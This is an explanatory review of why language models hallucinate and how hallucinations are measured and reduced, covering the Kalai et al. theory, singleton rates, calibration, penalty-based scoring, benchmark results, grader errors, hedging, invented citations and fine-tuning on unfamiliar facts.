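# Reducing hallucinations in language models through fine-tuning, dynamic reasoning and embedding-level learning

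## What hallucinations are and why training produces them

A large language model is a computer program that writes answers, essays or code by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that such a model presents as fact. Hallucinations occur even in answers to ordinary questions, and some have appeared in court filings as citations to cases that never existed. Researchers have tried three broad ways to reduce them: training the model further, having it reason and check more before it answers, and learning from the numbers it computes internally.

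In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They requested a date only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none gave the correct title or year.

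The prompt had allowed the model to say "I don't know", which is called an abstention. Each response to a factual question is therefore correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model can lower its error rate without learning new facts by abstaining where it would have been wrong.

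Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, as when a summary reverses a finding of the document. In another example, Kalai and his co-authors asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 7. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the invented birthdays, contradicts the training data or outside reality. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because the prompt contains everything needed to count the Ds but nothing that would reveal a birthday.

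### Tokens, vectors and the stages of training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "DEEPSEEK", for example, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. The model works on these tokens rather than on letters, which partly explains why it has trouble counting letters. It looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions, so the vector for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "loan". The vectors inside the layers are called internal representations or hidden states. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then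 picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how its layers compute, and a large model has billions of them. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the model computes new internal representations for every piece of text.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. They usually measure its performance by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the real text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower that probability was. This stage produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, points out that pretraining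 gives the model only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a pretrained model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training adjusts it towards those with higher rewards. Many papers call this whole stage "post-training".

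Fine-tuning thus changes the weights. The terms for the other two routes have no settled definition in the literature. "Dynamic reasoning" here means letting the amount and kind of work before an answer depend on the question. The model might think at length, sample several answers and compare them, check a draft, or search the web. This changes the text the model has produced or retrieved by the time it answers, but not its weights. "Embedding-level learning" here means methods that learn from or act on embeddings and internal representations as well as text. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that uses the internal representations to predict something, such as whether an answer is true, without changing the model. Steering alters the internal representations while the model runs but leaves the weights alone. Other methods use signals from the internal representations in training,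 which does change the weights. The routes overlap in practice, since developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think longer or when to search.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Language models repeat some of the falsehoods found on the internet, but Kalai and his three co-authors show that a base model should produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They assume clean text because it is the favourable case, and expect real, noisy text to lead to more errors. Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces an article of the same title by these four researchers in *Nature*.

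The claim needs a proof because some models never make errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes from a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives examples: a model that always outputs "I don't know", one that recites true training statements at random, and one that matches the distribution of the training text exactly. The first two are useless as models of language because they give zero probability to true sentences that they never output, which makes the cross-entropy loss on those sentences infinite. The third would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem therefore has to apply to models that fit language reasonably well and have seen a finite amount of it.

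The argument uses an easier task, called Is-It-Valid, which is to label each plausible statement as valid or as an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the test items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training distribution, and half are errors, sampled uniformly at random.

Any base model can take this test. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and labels the statement valid if the probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model does badly on the test, it must also do badly at generating:

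error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model, used as a classifier in the way just described, labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. Where the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any one question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.
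- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. They make up some share of what the model generates and some share of the training distribution, and δ is the gap between these two shares.

The proof splits the statements at the threshold, a probability of 1/|E|. The classifier accepts any error that the model gives a higher probability. Each error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so each accepted error adds at least twice its test weight to the model's error rate. The classifier rejects all statements at or below the threshold, including valid ones that make up some share b of the training distribution and hence b/2 of the test. Up to the gap δ, the model puts the same share b of its probability at or below the threshold. Very little of this probability can be on valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them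 and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, must be on errors.

For example, suppose every question asks for a person's birthday in a fixed format, with leap days excluded. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model mislabels 10% of the test items, its error rate is at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − δ, or about 19.5% − δ.

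Suppose, as an example that would produce these numbers, that the training text always gives a date and the model has learned the dates for 80% of the questions. For the other 20%, it assigns each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date for a fifth of the valid items, which is 10% of the whole test. When the model answers questions, it is wrong on 20% × 364/365 of them, or 19.9%. Here δ is zero, and the bound is very close to the actual error rate.

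### Where the misclassification comes from

The inequality links a model's errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones. This can be difficult because the model is of the wrong kind for the task. Kalai and his co-authors give the example of the trigram model, a standard tool of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model can use only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must treat them alike, and it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it has processed.

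The letter count is also an error of this type. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts the Ds reliably, although its training data was probably similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Adding intermediate steps can therefore remove such an error. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a good cipher.

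Arbitrary facts follow no pattern that a model can learn. OpenAI's post illustrates this with two ways of labelling pet photographs. With enough labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm will ever do well at predicting the pets' birthdays, because nothing in the picture determines the date. Spelling and matching brackets are like the cats and dogs task because they follow rules, and large models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays, dissertation titles and the dates of obscure events can't be inferred from other examples, so a model can know them only if they appeared in its training data.

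### Facts that appear only once

One can estimate the error rate on arbitrary facts from the training text alone, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has recorded a thousand butterflies and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet on the list. Turing's estimate is the number of species recorded exactly once, divided by a thousand. If the naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many others still missing from the list.

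Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Their theorem concerns facts for which the right answer is random and independent from one question to the next. Whatever the learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

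If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The middle terms are small when there is enough text. For birthdays, 2/|E| is half a percentage point. The term with N subtracts about 12 points when N is a million and half a point when N is a billion, so the bound is strong only for large collections.

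In the theorem, a model may memorise every fact it has met, even those it met only once. The theorem uses the once-only facts to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, and the errors fall on those missing facts. Since the answer to an unseen question has no influence on training, the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training has finished. The classifier can then do no better than a coin toss on these questions, so it gets half of them wrong in the test. The factor of 2 in the inequality doubles that half, which makes the error rate about equal to the share of missing facts.

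Kalai and his colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not exceed the singleton rate by more than a small sampling term. Their example model memorises every answer in its training data, abstains on the rest as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses uniformly. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on an earlier version of the theorem, similarly gives the hallucination rate of a calibrated model as roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training data.

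Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took film records from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and repeated the records in varying proportions to control how many appeared only once. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 records and had each model generate 10,000 records. The share of false records rose almost linearly, from about 0% when no training record appeared only once to about 50% when all of them did.

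That is half the slope one might expect, but it does not contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which grew in these models along with the share of once-only facts. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients vary with the type and size of model, and they draw only the qualitative conclusion. A bigram model is also much simpler than a modern chatbot, but they confirmed the direction of the effect with biographical text in fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

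How far the result applies depends on how arbitrary the facts are. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that the 2024 version of the theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, assumes every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fits a novel's publication date, but not the comparison of two decimal numbers, which a model can get right by applying the rule even if it has never seen that pair. Scientific hypotheses fall in between, because known materials make some unknown materials more plausible than others.

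Uzunoglu and co-authors therefore add a band of candidate statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. A model that generates statements from this band will produce some truths it was never given and some falsehoods, in a ratio that depends on how plausible the candidates are. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one hallucination per discovery. The team then trained models on materials science and gene regulation data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. The models trained on more such facts recovered more results that postdated their original training data. Removing rare facts from the training text, which the singleton result might seem to support, would therefore also reduce the number of discoveries.

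### What calibration does in the argument

The bounds so far all include a calibration term, δ, and they tell us little if δ is large. In general, a model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The theorem's requirement that δ be small is weaker, since δ only compares totals at a single threshold. A model that gives every string the same probability meets this requirement without any knowledge of the language.

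Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by some factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor, taken where the factor equals 1, has magnitude δ. So if δ is not close to zero, a slight adjustment would lower the loss, and training to minimise the loss should find it if the model is flexible enough to make it. As evidence, Kalai and his co-authors reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but less well after reinforcement learning. The charts cover a single model from 2023 and questions with four options, so they are weaker support than the mathematical argument.

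The birthday model from above shows what happens when δ grows. If it abstains on the 20% of questions for which it has not learned the date, it makes no errors. Its misclassification rate stays at 10%, because when used as a classifier it still rejects the right dates for those questions. But all of its output now lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ rises from zero to 20% and the lower bound drops to just below zero. The model avoids errors by departing from the distribution of its training text, in which people state dates and seldom write that they don't know them.

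Miao and Kearns exploited the same term in a different way. They deliberately worsened calibration by repeating a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%, which made their models overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried.

The bound applies to calibrated base models and doesn't settle whether finished models must hallucinate. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, even if that makes it less calibrated to the training text. One reason it has only partly done so so far is that most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

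## How to measure hallucinations, and where current models stand

Under that kind of scoring, a model loses no points for a wrong guess. If it has no information about someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, whereas "I don't know" always earns zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore one with the same information that abstains when unsure. In the *Nature* article that Georgia Tech announced, Kalai and his co-authors prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining under this rule, however unsure the model is.

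The OpenAI post by Kalai and colleagues compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. So o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate, but its error rate was almost three times as high.

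That two-point lead doesn't mean that o4-mini knows more. For the *Nature* article, researchers ran both models again, once with the bare questions and once with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Per hundred questions, it abstained about 62 fewer times and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had been on questions it would have answered wrongly. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the bare questions was also six points lower in this run than in the post, so small differences between separately run tests mean little.

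Developers mostly compare models on a few well-known tests, or benchmarks. Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten of them, taken from four popular leaderboards, and found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, so an abstention may still score lower than an invented answer. They argue that special hallucination tests can't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their review covers scoring rules, not developers' decisions, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Still, a method that reduces hallucinations is harder to adopt if it also lowers a model's scores on the main benchmarks.

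### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. The idea is old: the *Nature* article cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

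points from guessing. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so guessing pays only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

- With L = 0, t is 0 and the model should always guess. This is plain accuracy.
- With L = 1, t is 50%. The average score under this rule is the net score, which is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly.
- With L = 3, t is 75%.
- With L = 9, t is 90%.

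For example, if a model is 80% confident in an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.6 points when L is 1, 0.2 when L is 3 and −1 when L is 9. The model should therefore abstain when L is 9.

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts the scores to the penalty scale, so 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

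No single value of L suits every question. Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion. An error like this does much less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign values to these outcomes. A model that isn't told the penalty may therefore lose points for being more or less cautious than the test's designers intended. Kalai's team proposes writing the scoring rule into the question. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, which keeps the rule from the model.

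### What happens when the model knows the rule

The *Nature* article tests the proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of early 2026. It examines which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

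The table below shows scores out of 100, without the check before each arrow and with the check after it. "Rule stated" means that the prompt included the rule for scoring errors and abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Net score, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
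| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the error rate. With the rule hidden, the check cut GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to 14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 28% to 9%. It also lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, because two answers sometimes disagree even though the first is right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that removes about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

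The check improved every score when the prompt stated the rule. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the method for that column. A model told never to abstain can't use a check that ends in abstention, so they had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The table also shows that a penalty favours the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule mainly lets the model adapt by itself. Without the check, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 when the prompt included the penalty.

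In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the threshold in the prompt was higher, but they still answered too often. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Stating the rule can therefore reveal overconfidence that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

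The case study used one set of questions and each model's default settings, so it doesn't fairly compare the four companies' models. Ordinary users also rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and his colleagues acknowledge that tests with a hidden rule are closer to everyday use in this respect.

### Error rate, hallucination rate and net score

Published "hallucination rates" can differ greatly for the same set of answers, because evaluators divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Many papers divide by all questions, which gives the error rate. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, calculates its Omniscience hallucination rate by dividing by only the responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions).

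Suppose two models each give 5 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 90 right, so 5 of its remaining 10 responses are wrong and its Omniscience hallucination rate is 50%. The second gets 50 right, so its rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, even though users would receive the same number of wrong answers from both. A model that always abstained would be useless but have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis' benchmark tests factual recall. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports the new results.

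As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with an Omniscience hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures determine its accuracy. If the accuracy is a, the error rate is 0.11 × (1 − a), and the net score is the difference between them:

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

The solution is a = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. Carbon therefore answered about 5% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the remaining 37%.

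The same arithmetic fills in the gaps for other models. The rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | Omniscience, earlier questions | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
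| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |

GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate was 86% because it rarely abstained when it lacked the right answer. Its results date from April 2026 and include questions that the company has since removed as too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with Carbon's.

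### Which model is best depends on the penalty

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon took the same test, and which one ranks higher depends on how errors are scored. Fable had the highest accuracy of any model, nine points above Carbon's, but it made almost five times as many errors as Carbon. Fable ranks higher if errors carry no penalty, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a correct one. With a penalty of L = 3, Carbon would score about 45 points on the same answers and Fable close to zero.

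At L = 9, Carbon would still score about 18, because roughly 93% of the answers it gave were right. The models in the SimpleQA case study all scored below zero at L = 3, even though they were told the penalty. The questions were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but Carbon's result suggests that a model can now decline most of the questions it can't answer correctly and still get more than half of a hard test right.

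Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been higher than 46. Combined with the 4% rate, this means its accuracy was at most about 48%. Argon therefore gives very few wrong answers but leaves at least about half of the questions without a full answer. Whether this is better than Carbon's 5% of errors and 59% of correct answers again depends on how harmful an error is.

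The best scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in April 2026, and Carbon scored 54 on a set without the easiest questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which suggests that training on the public questions doesn't explain the rise.

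### Long answers and conversations

Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tests one fact, but a legal memo or a medical summary may contain dozens of claims. If a model gets 1% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 39% of its 50-claim answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). To reduce that share to 5%, the model's error rate would have to fall to about one claim in a thousand.

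In practice, errors are often not independent, because a model may build on its own earlier mistake. For the same error rate per claim, more answers then have no errors, but the rest have more errors each. The average is still one error for every two answers.

Long answers also don't fit neatly into correct, wrong and abstained. A biography with forty true statements and one false date is mostly right but may still do harm. Evaluators can split such a text into claims and check each one, or they can set a rule for the whole text. Artificial Analysis uses a strict rule in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give it a zero if it contains even one material hallucination, regardless of how well it meets the other criteria. This makes the penalty for inventing something part of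 the main score, much as Kalai and his co-authors recommend.

The benchmark *HalluHard* (2026) checks claims in conversations of several turns, where references and facts pile up and an early mistake can carry over into later replies. It starts from 950 questions in law, medicine, research and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails the check or its content lacks support. Checking the content can catch cases where the source is real but doesn't support what the model wrote, which a search for invented titles would miss.

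On *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. In the *Nature* case study, the same model answered only about 30% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, but it also abstained on about a third. The two tests count different things, and *HalluHard*'s questions are deliberately difficult, so neither gives a general hallucination rate for the model. *HalluHard* reports that model size, reasoning effort, question type and position in the conversation all affect the rate. Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience in November 2026.

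### Mistakes by the graders

Few evaluators can check thousands of free-form answers by hand, so they often use another language model as the grader. In the SimpleQA case study, GPT-4.1 sorted every response into correct, wrong or no answer. The *Nature* article notes that such graders misjudge even some mathematical answers and sometimes accept long responses that are wrong. A developer who trains or selects models with such a grader may therefore reward long, plausible errors.

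Grading mistakes matter more as models get better. Suppose a grader marked 2% of Gemini 4 Carbon's correct answers as wrong. This would add 1.2 percentage points to its error rate, about a quarter of the 4.6% that the published figures imply. For o4-mini on SimpleQA, the same grading mistake would add half a percentage point to an error rate of 75%.

Human graders can also make the same mistake as one another. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that asks which chief is meant has sensibly abstained.

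Two authors scored the responses, and they agreed on whether an answer was correct for 92.5% of a sample that both had scored. But graders can agree because they apply the same wrong rule, and both had marked requests for clarification as errors. Before the final analysis, the team reviewed all 468 replies that contained a request for clarification or a refusal, and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions, a third of all replies to such questions. After the correction, 34.5% of the replies to incomplete questions counted as wrong. Without it, the share would have been nearly twice as high.

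### Whether the wording marks a guess

A wrong answer is less harmful if the model makes clear that it is guessing. If answers are scored only as correct or wrong, "It was 1987" and "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987" get the same score, although a reader would treat them differently. Sadi and colleagues therefore recorded the words of uncertainty that the models used unprompted.

The models asked for clarification or refused to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

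Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged wrong answers more often than correct ones (24.7% versus 11.1%), and hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time. But a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

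The team summarised this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more uncertain wording than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC was 0.56, where 1 means the wording separates wrong answers from correct ones perfectly and 0.5 is no better than chance. The models also did not clearly hedge more when they were guessing what the question was about. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

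The 75.3% figure may not apply to every chatbot. The study included no proprietary models, and it turned reasoning off or used the lowest setting available. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The study also counted answers with milder qualifications, such as "likely", as unhedged. The typical wrong answer was a plain statement with no sign of doubt, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely".

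Evaluators can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number and measure its calibration, or how closely that confidence matches its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and the error was above 70% for most models when Kalai and his co-authors reviewed the benchmark. They point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the maximum. A stated confidence helps only if the model or the user acts on it, for instance by withholding answers below a threshold.

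### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are among the best-known hallucinations and are easier to check than most claims. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that these two rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

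This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that they retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect by release date, and called the finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, including invented references and miscounted letters. Another 34% had weakened, including false statements in niche subjects and invented names of software packages, both of which still occur. An effect that has expired in the trend can still be strong in an individual model.

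The results appeared on a web page on 2 November 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a news report in *Nature*, notes they had not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks the results would probably have been out of date after months of review.

The difference between references and niche facts fits the previous section's explanation of errors. Authors and publishers mention most papers many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in the references of other papers. The *Nature* article therefore attributes invented references more to models storing common facts poorly than to facts being rare in the training data. A better model can store common facts more reliably, but it can't supply facts missing from its training data.

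Invented references have nevertheless become more common in published research. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on an audit in *The Lancet*, in which a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of four large databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as busier paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers.

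Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 in more than three years of papers. The two audits cover different collections, since Yin also included preprints (papers posted before peer review). Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the count depends heavily on how researchers decide that a reference doesn't exist.

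The audits and the retest are consistent with each other. A biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 reflect the models people used in 2025. Many people also still use older models, as Topaz pointed out in response to the retest. The number of falsehoods that reach readers depends not only on the newest model's error rate but also on which models people use, how much they use them and whether anyone checks the output.

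## Choosing the examples and preferences for fine-tuning

Developers can change how often a model guesses by choosing which answers to train it on. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the tokens of the example answer. The loss falls whenever the example answer becomes more probable, even if the model had no information pointing to that answer.

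Suppose an example asks where Benedict is and gives the answer "Hubbard County", but pretraining taught the model nothing about Benedict. The model can memorise the pair, which takes many repetitions. It can also lower the loss a little by learning to answer such questions with a place name, stated without reservation. This lowers the loss on every unfamiliar example of this kind at once, but it teaches the model to invent answers.

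If a model can't tell which answer belongs to which unfamiliar question, its loss is lowest when it predicts the same mix of answers for all of them, in the proportions found among the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this a "blind guess" in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions about familiar content, the model favoured the right letter. The less familiar the content, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

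### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Researchers had suspected for some years that new facts in fine-tuning data encourage hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first had to find out which answers the model knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the program always picks the most probable token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. This gave 170 answers per question and four categories:

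- Highly known (24% of questions): the greedy answer is right with all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23%): the greedy answer is right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

Sampling can miss knowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of producing the right answer, a dozen independent samples will all miss it about 89% of the time, and 160 will all miss it about 20% of the time. A lucky guess can also make an unknown fact look known, especially if there are few possible answers. The sorting worked well in this case, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the model how likely the correct answer was to be true. When both methods marked the same number of questions unknown, this one included more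 questions that the model later answered correctly.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained models on them for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions were all new. The models answered every question, so each point of lost accuracy added a point to the error rate.

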